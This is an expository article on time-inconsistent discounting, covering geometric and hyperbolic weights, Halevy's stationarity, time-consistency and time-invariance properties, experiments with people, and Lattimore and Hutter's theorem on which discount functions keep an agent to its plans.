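# Time-Inconsistent Discounting: How an Agent That May Live Forever Comes to Revise Its Plans, and How It Can Plan Around This

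## Discounted rewards and the change of mind

Discounting a reward means giving it less weight because it comes later. People discount rewards, and economists build discounting into most models of saving and spending. Computer scientists also build it into artificial agents, partly because the rewards of an agent that never dies could otherwise add up to infinity. Time-inconsistent discounting leads an agent to revise its plans merely because time has passed. For example, it may plan to wait for the larger of two rewards, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. With other ways of discounting, the plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow, provided nothing unexpected happens.

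In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will follow it, even if every expectation behind it comes true. He concluded that the person generally will not. Strotz assumed that the plan covers a finite period because, he argued, people have only idle curiosity about what happens after several millennia. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extended the problem to an agent that may live forever and whose way of discounting may change as it ages.

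### Rewards, histories and policies

Time runs in steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A step can be a day or a millisecond. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives a reward and an observation. The reward is a number that measures how good that step is for the agent, and the observation is everything else the agent perceives. The history is the record of all actions, rewards and observations so far. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. For each history and action, it determines the probabilities of the next reward and observation.

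A policy is a plan that specifies the agent's action after every possible history, including histories the agent never expects to see.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, illustrate these terms with a diner who eats either pizza or Chinese food every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same meal twice in a row. Pizza gives a reward of 1.0, or 0.7 if the diner also had it the night before. Chinese food gives 0.8, or 0.5 if repeated. The policy "always eat pizza" gives rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and so on. The policy "eat pizza unless you had it last night" gives 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and so on. Nothing here is random, so each policy leads to a single stream of rewards. In a random environment, a policy leads to a stream of expected rewards, the average for each step over everything that might happen.

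To choose between policies, the agent must compare whole streams of rewards, so it needs a way to turn each stream into a single number.

### Samuelson's weighted sum

The usual way comes from a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson's main aim was to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income, not just to rank one income above another. He imagined observing a person who has to spread a sum of money over several years, because that person must weigh gains in satisfaction against each other. The theory of choice over time was a by-product of this attempt to measure satisfaction.

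In the version with discrete steps that Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give in their review of the field, the value of a plan is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a weight. The weight of a reward n steps away is

(1/(1 + ρ))ⁿ

where ρ is the discount rate. This is compound interest run backwards. At a rate of 5 percent per step, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.95 if it comes one step from now and about 0.91 if it comes two steps from now.

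In a passage that Fievet quotes, Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum, and denied that the formula had any bearing on welfare. Economists still adopted it almost at once, although nobody had tested it. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to the familiar interest formula.

One discount rate leaves no room for an agent that weighs the future in some other pattern. A more general notation does. Write d(k,t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward received at time t. The age k is simply the number of the step at which the agent is now deciding. If r(t) is the reward at step t, then the value of a plan to an agent of age k is

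V(k) = d(k,k)·r(k) + d(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

The sum starts at the present step because the agent can no longer affect past rewards. If the agent's life has no last step, the sum has infinitely many terms and may not be finite.

The weights form a table with one row for each age. The agent judges plans by the first row at age 1 and by the second row one step later, at age 2. Only the proportions within a row matter, because doubling every weight in it doubles the value of every plan and leaves their ranking unchanged.

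With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the first three evenings, alternating is better than always eating pizza. The diner who alternates gets 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 2.53, while the diner who always eats pizza gets 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.7, or about 2.20.

A weighted sum loses information about how rewards vary over time, so two streams with the same total have the same value even if one is flat and the other swings widely. Economists usually add a further restriction, that today's satisfaction does not depend on what the person consumed yesterday. Samuelson and other early users of the model doubted this restriction. Lattimore and Hutter drop it by letting rewards depend on the history, so their diner can get tired of pizza.

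### Five ways to discount

The table lists the discount functions that matter most for the change of mind. A reward's delay, t − k, is the number of steps from now until it arrives.

| Discount function | Weight d(k,t) | Example | Weights at delays 0, 1, 2, 3 | Weight at delay 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | γ = 0.95 | 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | κ = 0.2 | 1, 0.83, 0.71, 0.63 | 0.14 |
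| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = k, otherwise βδ^(t−k) | β = 0.7, δ = 0.98 | 1, 0.69, 0.67, 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Constant-horizon | 1 if t−k < H, otherwise 0 | H = 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | m = 4, agent of age 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Geometric discounting, which economists also call exponential, is the form Samuelson used, with γ standing for 1/(1 + ρ). Each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ. Lattimore and Hutter mention one natural reason for an agent to discount this way. If it has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at every step and does not care what happens afterwards, then γⁿ is its chance of still being alive n steps from now.

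Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then slowly. With κ = 0.2 per day, the first day of delay reduces a reward's weight by 17 percent, but the thirty-first reduces what is left by less than 3 percent. This makes the hyperbolic agent more farsighted at long delays. At 100 days its weight is about 0.048, eight times that of the geometric agent in the table. Psychologists arrived at this form by fitting curves to choices. Frederick and colleagues trace it to Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987, after George Ainslie suggested the simpler 1/t in 1975.

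The quasi-hyperbolic function approximates the shape of the hyperbolic one with simpler mathematics. It multiplies the weight of every later reward by an extra factor, β, and after that first drop the weights fall geometrically by the factor δ.

A constant-horizon agent counts the next H steps in full, including the present one, and ignores the rest. Programs for games such as chess do roughly this when they search a fixed number of moves ahead. A fixed-lifetime agent counts every step in full up to a fixed date and ignores the rest. The two agents in the table have identical weights at age 1. At age 2, the constant-horizon agent still counts three steps, with weights 1, 1, 1, 0, while the fixed-lifetime agent is one step closer to its end and counts only two, with weights 1, 1, 0, 0.

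Strotz drew the same distinction with a glass of champagne. The weight that someone gives to drinking it next September 26 may depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is the person's birthday. If the weight depends on the delay, it will probably rise as the day approaches, but if it depends on the birthday, it stays the same. A discount function that depends only on the delay is called sliding because it moves with the agent as the agent ages. The constant-horizon function, both hyperbolic functions and the geometric function are all sliding.

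An age-dependent discount function may change shape as the agent grows older. Lattimore and Hutter allow for such functions because children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, whereas adults also think about retirement. The notation d(k,t) already covers these cases, since one row of the table need not resemble the next.

### The reversal

Suppose an agent that discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.2 per day can have either 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days. (Frederick and colleagues illustrate with similar dollar amounts.) The 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 100/7, or about 14.3. The 110 is worth 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 110/7.2, or about 15.3. The agent therefore plans to wait the extra day for the 110.

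Thirty days later the choice is between 100 today and 110 tomorrow. The 100 is now worth its full value, and the 110 is worth 110/1.2, or about 91.7. So the agent takes the 100 and abandons its plan.

The agent drops its plan without having learned anything new. The amounts and dates are the ones it expected, and it enjoys the rewards as much as it expected to. An agent that heard the payer was going bankrupt would also drop the plan, but it would have an ordinary, good reason. Here, only the agent's age has changed, and with it the discount weights it uses to compare rewards.

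An agent prefers the 110 as long as the weight of the later day is more than 100/110, or about 91 percent, of the weight of the earlier one. For the hyperbolic agent, this ratio is about 97 percent when the earlier reward is 30 days away and only 83 percent when it is immediate. The ratio falls to 100/110 exactly five days before the earlier reward, when both rewards are worth 50. The agent therefore keeps to its plan for 25 days and changes its mind in the last five.

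For a geometric agent the proportion is γ at every distance. With γ = 0.95, the agent values the 110 above the 100 both at 30 days (22.4 against 21.5) and on the day itself (104.5 against 100). With γ = 0.85, it is more impatient and prefers the 100, but it also keeps the same preference throughout. Impatience alone, however strong, doesn't produce a reversal. Samuelson had already made the same point in another passage that Fievet quotes, where he remarked that a person who keeps discounting afresh from the present moment will make the same decisions as one who settles everything at the start.

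The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table also reverses its preference, but only at the last moment. While both rewards are in the future, the later reward keeps a proportion δ, or 98 percent, of the value it would have at the earlier date, so the agent prefers the 110. Once the 100 is immediate, the extra factor of 0.7 applies only to the 110, which is then worth 110 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 75, and the agent prefers the 100.

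A reversal can also run towards patience. A constant-horizon agent with H = 31 counts rewards up to 30 days away in full and later ones not at all. At first the 100 is 30 days away and the 110 is 31 days away, so the agent plans to take the 100. The next day both rewards are inside its horizon, and it switches to the 110.

### How far people behave this way

Experiments with people made these weights popular. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers, as Frederick and colleagues report them, were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These correspond to yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent, whereas a geometric discounter's rate would have stayed the same. But in a 2001 experiment Daniel Read found about equal rates for three successive eight-month periods, and a lower rate when people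 judged the full two years at once. The discount rate may therefore depend more on the length of an interval than on how far off it is, in which case falling rates like Thaler's do not prove that people use hyperbolic weights.

Some experiments test the reversal more directly. In Green, Fristoe and Myerson's *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes* (1994), subjects chose between hypothetical sums of money. When they preferred a smaller, sooner sum, adding the same delay to both sums led them to prefer the larger, later one. In Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank.

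These experiments compare how a person chooses between near rewards with how the same person chooses between distant ones. As Frederick and colleagues point out, this comparison alone does not show that the person changes their mind. That conclusion requires the assumption that the person's weights slide forward with time, so that if asked again thirty days later, they will treat the once-distant pair as they treat the near pair now.

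Studies that asked the same people twice have given mixed results. With money, some have found shifts in both directions about equally often, but with food the shift can be large. *Exponential discounting anomalies* summarises a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which 200 people chose a snack for the following week. About half chose a healthy one. When they could choose again at the moment of eating, only 25 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women chose a healthy one. However, a chocolate bar within reach may tempt people for reasons that have little to do with a discount function.

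An agent with hyperbolic weights will reverse its choice between 100 and 110 whether or not human beings have such weights, because the reversal follows from the arithmetic.

### The waiting game

With the 100 and the 110, the damage is small and happens once. Lattimore and Hutter use a different example, in which the agent faces a similar temptation at every step and there is no last step. The rules are these:

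- At step n the agent may collect a reward of n/(n+1). The game is then over, and every later reward is zero.
- Or it may wait. It then receives nothing at that step and moves on to step n + 1, where it has the same two options.

The reward for collecting is therefore 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and 0.99 at step 99. Waiting always increases the reward, but by a smaller amount each time. The first wait adds 1/6, the second 1/12, and the third 1/20. The reward never reaches 1, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

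The game involves no chance, and the agent knows all the rewards from the beginning. To an agent of age k, the value of collecting at step n is d(k,n) × n/(n+1). The agent faces a choice at step n only if it has waited at every earlier step, so a policy is an endless list with one entry, "collect" or "wait", for each step. The first "collect" on the list determines what the agent receives, and the later entries specify what it would do if it had failed to collect at that step.

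## Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

At age 1, an agent in the waiting game can work out the step at which it would most like to collect. Whether it collects at that step depends on how it weighs rewards at every age in between. If the later rows of its table of weights rank the remaining options as the first row does, the agent keeps to its plan. Economists have often confused this requirement, time consistency, with stationarity and time invariance. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) defines the three properties separately, proves that any two of them imply the third, and tests which of them people's choices have.

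### Three definitions

Suppose that on June 1 an agent compares a payment of 100 on June 4 with one of 110 on June 6, and a payment of 100 on June 14 with one of 110 on June 16. On June 11, it compares the second pair again.

Stationarity means that the agent makes the same choice in both comparisons on June 1. At a given age, its choice depends only on the amounts and the gap between the dates, not on how far away the dates are.

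Time consistency means that on June 11 the agent ranks the June 14 and June 16 payments the same way it did on June 1. The payment dates stay fixed while the agent gets older.

Time invariance means that the agent's choice between payments depends on how far away they are when it chooses, not on the date. If it is offered payments three and five days away on June 1, and the same amounts at the same delays on June 11, it chooses the same way both times. Every sliding discount function has this property.

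Each property must hold for all amounts and dates. Let (x,s) ~ₖ (y,t) mean that an agent of age k is indifferent between x at time s and y at time t. Assume that no weight is zero, and let q(k,t) = d(k,t+1)/d(k,t), the proportion of its weight that a reward keeps when it is delayed from t to t+1. The conditions below apply to every age k, every number of steps n, and all dates from k onwards.

| Property | Halevy's condition | Condition on the weights |
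|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | (x,s) ~ₖ (y,t) if and only if (x,s+n) ~ₖ (y,t+n) | q(k,t) = q(k,t+n) |
| Time consistency | (x,s+n) ~ₖ (y,t+n) if and only if (x,s+n) ~ₖ₊ₙ (y,t+n) | q(k,t+n) = q(k+n,t+n) |
| Time invariance | (x,s) ~ₖ (y,t) if and only if (x,s+n) ~ₖ₊ₙ (y,t+n) | q(k,t) = q(k+n,t+n) |

In the table of weights, stationarity means that each row is geometric, though the factor may differ between rows. Time invariance means that all rows have the same shape when counted from the agent's current age. Time consistency means that each row is proportional to the row above it, leaving out the step that is now past.

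### Any two imply the third

The conditions on the weights involve only three numbers: q(k,t), q(k,t+n) and q(k+n,t+n). Each property makes two of them equal, so the proof takes three short steps:

- Stationarity and time invariance imply time consistency, because q(k,t+n) = q(k,t) = q(k+n,t+n).
- Stationarity and time consistency imply time invariance, because q(k,t) = q(k,t+n) = q(k+n,t+n).
- Time invariance and time consistency imply stationarity, because q(k,t) = q(k+n,t+n) = q(k,t+n).

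Halevy's proof has the same structure but uses the indifference relations directly, so it also covers people whose choices do not fit any discount function. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) extends the reasoning to payments that arrive at a random time. If the agent is time-invariant and time-consistent, adding the same delay to two such payments cannot change which one it prefers.

It follows that an agent has all three properties, only one, or none. An agent that changes its mind must therefore violate stationarity, time invariance, or both.

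### Each property on its own

The following discount functions show that each property can hold without the other two. All the numbers are proportions q, rounded to two places.

| Discount function | Age 1, step 2 against step 1 | Age 1, step 12 against step 11 | Age 11, step 12 against step 11 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | All three |
| Sliding hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.83 | Time invariance only |
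| Geometric, γ = 0.5 up to age 10, then 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Stationarity only |
| d(k,t) = 1/(t(t+1)) | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Time consistency only |

The hyperbolic agent, which planned to wait for the 110 and then took the 100, uses the same function of delay at every age. It changes its mind because that function is not geometric.

The agent whose discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as it ages changes its mind for a different reason. Suppose it can have 100 at step 20 or 150 at step 21. While it is young, each step of delay halves a reward's value, so 150 at step 21 is worth the same to it as 75 at step 20, and it plans to take the 100. It would plan the same for any other pair of neighbouring steps, near or distant. But at age 20 it values the 150 at 135, so it waits. It has become more patient, and nobody could have predicted this from the choices it made when young.

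The function 1/(t(t+1)) does not depend on the age k, so a reward at step 30 has the weight 1/930 whether the agent is 1 or 29 steps old. The agent therefore never has reason to revise its ranking of two future rewards, even though its weights are far from geometric. The proportion q is t/(t+2), which rises towards 1, so an extra step of waiting matters less to the agent as it gets older.

A hyperbolic agent whose κ rises with age has none of the properties.

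*Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) gives other examples of time consistency without stationarity or time invariance. One is a person who values consumption more in summer than in winter. Such a person may prefer to delay consumption by a month in spring but not in autumn, which violates stationarity, but the dates of summer are known in advance, so the preference gives no reason to revise a plan. Another is hyperbolic discounting by calendar date instead of delay. George Ainslie's early formula, 1/t, makes an agent time-consistent if t is the date, although it leads to changes of mind if t is the delay.

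### What one sitting can reveal

Suppose an experimenter tests the agent with weights 1/(t(t+1)) once, at age 1. Offered 100 now or 110 at the next step, it takes the 100, because the 110 is worth a third of its amount now, about 37. Offered 100 at step 30 or 110 at step 31, it chooses the 110, which is worth 110 × 30/32, or about 103, in step-30 terms. The sliding hyperbolic agent makes the same two choices. But when step 30 arrives, the hyperbolic agent takes the 100, while the first agent waits for the 110 as it planned.

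A reversal between near and distant pairs, observed in one sitting, is therefore evidence against stationarity. Frederick and colleagues said that inferring a change of mind from it requires a further assumption, which is time invariance. An agent can also abandon its plan without showing a reversal at any sitting, as does the agent whose discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity in 1960. In a 1964 passage quoted in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018), he and his colleagues specified that their postulates were "concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions. Drouhin suggests that later writers confused stationarity with time consistency because each property, under its own further assumptions, leads to geometric discounting. Halevy adds that most of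 the literature has assumed time invariance without stating it.

The confusion also matters for groups. Suppose two partners share an income and discount geometrically, one with a factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. If they have an equal say, their joint weights are the averages of their individual weights: 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.43 and so on. These fall by 30 percent at the first step and 24 percent at the next, so the joint preferences are not stationary, although each partner's are. Millner and Heal show that such a group can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance, although some economists had concluded that it must be time-inconsistent.

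If the partners keep an equal say at every meeting, their joint preferences are time-invariant, and they will revise their plans. To keep to their plans, they must multiply each partner's say by that partner's discount factor at every step and then rescale the shares to add up to one. After ten steps the patient partner has 99.7 percent of the say. Millner and Heal point out that this rule, though it may look unfair, is equivalent to giving the partners' lifetime satisfactions equal and constant weight, with both discounted to the starting date. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also derives group preferences that are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant.

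### Halevy's experiment

An experimenter has to question the same people at two dates to find out which properties their choices have. Halevy did this with first-year students at the University of British Columbia, in the weekly tutorials of an economics course. The students came every week anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. The regular meetings also gave them reason to trust that they would be paid.

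On the first day, each student filled in four choice lists of 12 lines each. Each line of a $100 list offered a choice between $100 and a payment one week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. On the $10 lists, the later payment rose from $9.90 to $11 in steps of 10 cents. For each amount, the sooner payment was immediate on one list and four weeks away on the other. Four weeks later, the students filled in a new list for each amount, choosing between an immediate payment and one a week later.

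On each list, Halevy recorded the later amount at which the student switched to waiting. A student who switches at $104 wants about $4 for waiting a week. With one switching point from each of the three 100-dollar lists, he could test all the properties:

- If a student switches at the same amount on both first-day lists, the choices are stationary.
- If the list for weeks 4 and 5 gives the same amount on the first day and in week 4, they are time-consistent.
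- If the lists with an immediate payment give the same amount on both days, they are time-invariant.

In the main treatment, the students knew from the start that they would choose again, and a coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice about weeks 4 and 5 would count. This could bias the results towards consistency, because a student might repeat the earlier answers to avoid the risk in the coin toss. Halevy therefore ran a second treatment with a gap of five weeks. These students knew only that the experiment had a second part, and the payment for that part depended on their final choices alone. After excluding students who missed a session or gave unusable answers, he analysed 117 students in the main treatment and 59 in the second.

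The results for the 100-dollar lists depend on how strictly one reads the answers. On the strict reading, any difference between two switching points violates a property. On the weak reading, a difference of $1 does not count as a violation, because a student who is indifferent on a line may choose either way.

| Properties of the choices | Main, strict | Main, weak | Second, strict | Second, weak |
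|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 56 | 22 | 27 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| None | 24 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 117 | 117 | 59 | 59 |

In the main treatment, 48 percent of the students were time-consistent on the strict reading and 60 percent on the weak one. In the second treatment, the figures were 42 and 56 percent, so the coin toss does not explain why so many students were consistent. Results from the 10-dollar lists were similar.

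On the strict reading, testing the students in a single sitting would have misclassified 40 of the 117, or about a third. It would have counted as consistent the 25 who were stationary but changed their minds four weeks later, and as inconsistent the 15 who were consistent but not stationary. Only 3 students in the main treatment and 5 in the second fitted the pattern of a sliding hyperbolic agent, who satisfies time invariance alone and is more impatient when the sooner payment is immediate.

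Some of this may be noise. A student with all three properties who makes a mistake on one list will appear to have only one property. Which property that is depends on the list, so if mistakes were equally common on all three lists, the three groups with a single property would be about the same size. The stationarity group is about twice as large as each of the others, but with so few students that could still be chance.

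The averages are better evidence. In the main treatment, the amount students required on average to give up an immediate $100 rose from $103.68 in week 0 to $104.92 in week 4, and in the second treatment it rose from $103.27 to $104.41. Random slips alone would rarely produce increases this large, so at least some students became more impatient between the two dates.

### Risk and lack of cash

Halevy offers two explanations that do not require attitudes to time to change. The first is that future payments seem risky. A student may not trust the experimenter at first, and so want a large premium to give up immediate money, but reason that if the experimenter is still paying in week 4, waiting a further week is safe. That student violates stationarity but is time-consistent, because the later choice follows the earlier reasoning. Others may expect to miss tutorials towards the end of term,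 which makes distant waits look riskier than near ones. Of the 15 students with time consistency alone, 8 were more impatient about the immediate payment and 7 about the distant one, so both worries may have played a part.

The other explanation is a lack of cash. A student who is short of money this week may take $100 now over any later amount on the list, even if a month ago the same student would have waited. In the main treatment, 25 students chose the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. Without these 25, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48 to 55 percent on the strict reading. But 15 of the 53 remaining students with stationary choices still changed their minds, so a lack of cash, at least by this crude measure, cannot be the full explanation.

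### Later tests of all three properties

Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2017), ran a similar test with 240 adults in farming households in rural Nigeria. Each participant divided ten vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and another ten between two and three months from now. Two months later, the interviewers returned unexpectedly and let the participants revise the second division.

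The participants and the method were quite different from Halevy's, but the results were similar. All three properties held for 37 percent of the participants, only stationarity held for about 20 percent, and only time consistency held for 19 percent. The remaining 24 percent violated both stationarity and time consistency. Only 10 percent violated both in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

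For *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) recruited a representative sample of 413 Danish adults in 2009 and questioned 182 of them again in 2010. They fitted a quasi-hyperbolic function to the answers and corrected for differences between those who took part and those who did not. In 2009 the average β was 1.002, statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the average Dane discounted geometrically. By 2010 the average β had fallen to 0.989, and the average yearly discount rate had fallen from 10.9 to 7.5 percent. Harrison and colleagues therefore reject both time invariance and time consistency for the population, although a test in 2009 alone would have detected neither violation.

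They also estimate that about 32 percent of Danes were time-consistent. Someone counts as consistent here if their β in 2010 was within 0.025 of 1 and their discount rate had moved by less than five percentage points. Wider limits would give a larger share.

Observing choices on two dates can reveal a change, but it isn't enough to tell a trend from a fluctuation. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, reports an experiment run with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway that surveyed University of Oregon students every two weeks for 12 weeks. Of the 153 students who completed the first survey, 79 completed all seven. The students chose between tickets in an earlier and a later draw for $300. In every survey except the last, the earlier draw was immediate in some choices and two weeks away in others.

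The students became less patient over time. Among the 79 who completed every survey, the average weight of a draw two weeks away, compared with an immediate one, fell from 0.969 to 0.941. Within any one survey, whether the earlier draw was immediate made no significant difference. But when students faced the same pair of draws again two weeks later, they were significantly less patient. Wiegand and his coauthors attribute 72 percent of the inconsistency to students making otherwise identical choices differently as time passed. They suspect that the trend is either a local drift or a side effect of answering the same questions repeatedly, and do not expect it to continue for years.

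The seven surveys provided 2,506 sets of three matching choices for testing the properties. On a strict reading, all three properties held in 34 percent of the sets, and none held in 36 percent. When differences of up to six tickets were ignored, these shares became 62 and 8 percent, so many apparent violations are small. Stationarity alone held in 15 percent of the sets on both readings. This was the most common of the three patterns in which only one property held, as it was in Halevy's main treatment and, narrowly, in Nigeria.

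These experiments make it unsafe to assume time invariance when studying people. They are weaker evidence for discount functions that change with age, as Lattimore and Hutter had in mind, because weeks or months are short compared with the time it takes to grow up. The changes also went in opposite directions, since the students in Canada and Oregon became less patient while the average discount rate in Denmark fell.

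### Schwarz's objection

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Halevy's result is as straightforward as it looks. The result is that any two of the three properties imply the third. Schwarz finds time consistency attractive as a requirement on rational agents but sees no reason why their preferences should be stationary. Time invariance seems to require only that the agent's basic tastes stay the same. Yet by Halevy's result, a time-consistent agent with unchanging tastes must apparently have stationary preferences too.

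Schwarz's counterexample is someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. This person had no wine yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will have some in nine days. They prefer to have wine today and prefer not to have it in ten days. These preferences violate stationarity, but they are time-consistent, because when the tenth day comes the person still prefers not to have wine. Their tastes have not changed either, because on both days they like wine if they had none the day before and dislike it if they had some.

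By Halevy's definition, however, this person is not time-invariant, since they want wine "today" on one day and not on the other. Schwarz concludes that the definition ignores what comes before and after a reward. The definition makes sense only if preferences are separable across time, meaning that the value of a reward does not depend on what the agent gets at other times. Halevy states in a footnote that he imposes no separability restrictions, but Schwarz thinks this is false.

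The proof is still valid, since it only substitutes one ranking for another. The wine drinker is not a counterexample, because they have only one of the three properties. The example does show that time invariance should not be read as "unchanging tastes". Schwarz is also right that a ranking of single dated rewards means little unless we know what else the agent will receive. We could stipulate that it receives nothing else, but as he notes, almost no real choice is like that.

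Ranking whole streams instead of single rewards removes part of the difficulty. Millner and Heal define the three properties for complete future consumption streams, after every possible consumption history. Any two of the properties still imply the third, even without assuming separability. But their definition of time invariance requires the agent to rank future streams the same way regardless of what it consumed in the past. The wine drinker violates this requirement, because yesterday's glass affects today's choice.

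Schwarz therefore proposes that the streams should extend into the past as well. Time invariance would then mean that the agent ranks options the same way whenever its past and its possible futures are the same relative to the present. The wine drinker is time-invariant in this sense and time-consistent, but not stationary. Under this definition, two of the properties no longer imply the third, so the objection succeeds for preferences over things like wine.

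It does not carry over to the weights d(k,t), because these apply to rewards, not to glasses of wine. A reward may depend on the history, as it does for the diner who tires of pizza. Suppose the drinker discounts geometrically and gets a reward of 1 from wine after a day without it, −0.5 from wine after a day with it, and 0 from going without. The weights then have all three properties, and only the rewards reflect the drinker's varying appetite. The weighted sum does explicitly assume separability between rewards.

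The objection has more force against the experiments, because an experimenter sees people's choices about money but not the rewards they get from it. The value of $100 to a student depends on whether the rent is due that week. Janssens and colleagues consider someone who discounts geometrically but can neither save nor borrow. If this person expects to be poorer in two months, they already plan for it, so their choices violate stationarity but not time consistency. If the loss comes as a surprise, their choices violate time consistency but not stationarity. Their choices are not time-invariant in either case, even though their discount weights never change.

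The Nigerian results partly fit this. Among participants who had little access to credit and had lost more than 80 percent of their wealth between the two rounds, 47 percent made stationary choices at first and then moved money towards the earlier date. Only 18 percent of the other participants did so. Moving money earlier is an ordinary response to an unexpected loss, but researchers who record only the vouchers will count it as time inconsistency.

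## Which discount functions keep an agent to its plans

An agent with known rewards and weights never changes its ranking of two dated rewards if the rows in its table of weights are proportional. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that such an agent never revises its policy either. This needed a separate proof because a policy may involve chance, long histories and infinitely many rewards.

### The characterisation theorem

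Their theorem covers every table of weights d(k,t), including tables whose rows change shape with age:

*A discount function is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that d(k,t) = α(k)·d(1,t) at all times t from k on.*

An agent is time-consistent here if, at any two ages, it has the same best policies for the steps still ahead at both ages. Two policies that tie for best at one age must therefore also tie for best at the other.

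With geometric weights and γ = 0.95, the first row from step 2 on is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and so on, and the second row is 1, 0.95, 0.90, so α(2) is 1/0.95. For a fixed-lifetime agent, every α(k) is 1. The theorem does not restrict the shape of the first row. An agent whose first row begins 1, 0.2, 0.9 gives oddly little weight to step 2, but it will keep to its plans if its later rows have the same proportions.

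The 2011 version let α(k) be any real number, because it required every row to contain at least one positive weight. The journal version drops this requirement, so it must state that α(k) is positive. Otherwise a row of zeros, which makes the agent indifferent to everything, would count as a multiple of any other row.

### Why proportional rows are enough

Suppose an agent chooses its best policy at age 1 and later arrives at step k after some history. The rewards it has already received are the same whatever it does next, so they cannot affect the ranking of its options. Its plans for other histories do not matter either, because the value of a policy is an average over histories, and the agent can choose its actions after one history without changing what happens after another. A policy that is best at age 1 must therefore also be best from every history it can lead to, with rewards weighted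 as they were at age 1.

So the plan from age 1 maximises

d(1,k)·r(k) + d(1,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(1,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

where r(t) is the expected reward at step t, given the history so far. At age k, the agent maximises the same sum with every weight multiplied by α(k), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Why no other weights will do

Proving the converse requires an environment in which an agent whose rows are not proportional revises its plan. Lattimore and Hutter use a deterministic environment with a single choice between two rewards that arrive at different times.

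Consider first a reward at time t that has a positive weight at age 1 and a weight of zero at age k. If the agent can choose between nothing and a reward of 1 at time t, it prefers the reward at age 1 but is indifferent at age k, so its best policies at the two ages differ. The constant-horizon agent with H = 3 has the reverse pattern, giving step 4 no weight at age 1 and full weight at age 2.

If the zeros match but the rows are still not proportional, there must be two times, t₁ and a later t₂, for which the ratio of the weights differs between the two ages:

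d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁) ≠ d(1,t₂)/d(1,t₁)

Let r be the number midway between these two ratios, and offer the agent either r at t₁ or 1 at t₂. At any age, it prefers the earlier reward if r times the weight of t₁ exceeds the weight of t₂, which is to say if r is greater than the ratio at that age. Since r lies above one ratio and below the other, the agent takes the earlier reward at one age and waits at the other. (If r is greater than 1 and rewards may not exceed 1, dividing both rewards by r gives the same result.)

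Under sliding hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, the weights of steps 2 and 3 are 1/2 and 1/3 at age 1, so the ratio of step 3's weight to step 2's is about 0.667. At age 2 the weights are 1 and 1/2, and the ratio is 0.5. The midpoint of the two ratios is about 0.58, so the example has the agent choose between a reward of 0.58 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3.

| Age | Value of 0.58 at step 2 | Value of 1 at step 3 | Better option |
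|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 × 1/2 = 0.29 | 1 × 1/3 = 0.333 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.58 × 1 = 0.58 | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | Take the 0.58 |

The agent chooses differently at the two ages if the earlier reward is between 0.5 and 0.667. Below 0.5 it waits at both ages, and above 0.667 it takes the earlier reward at both.

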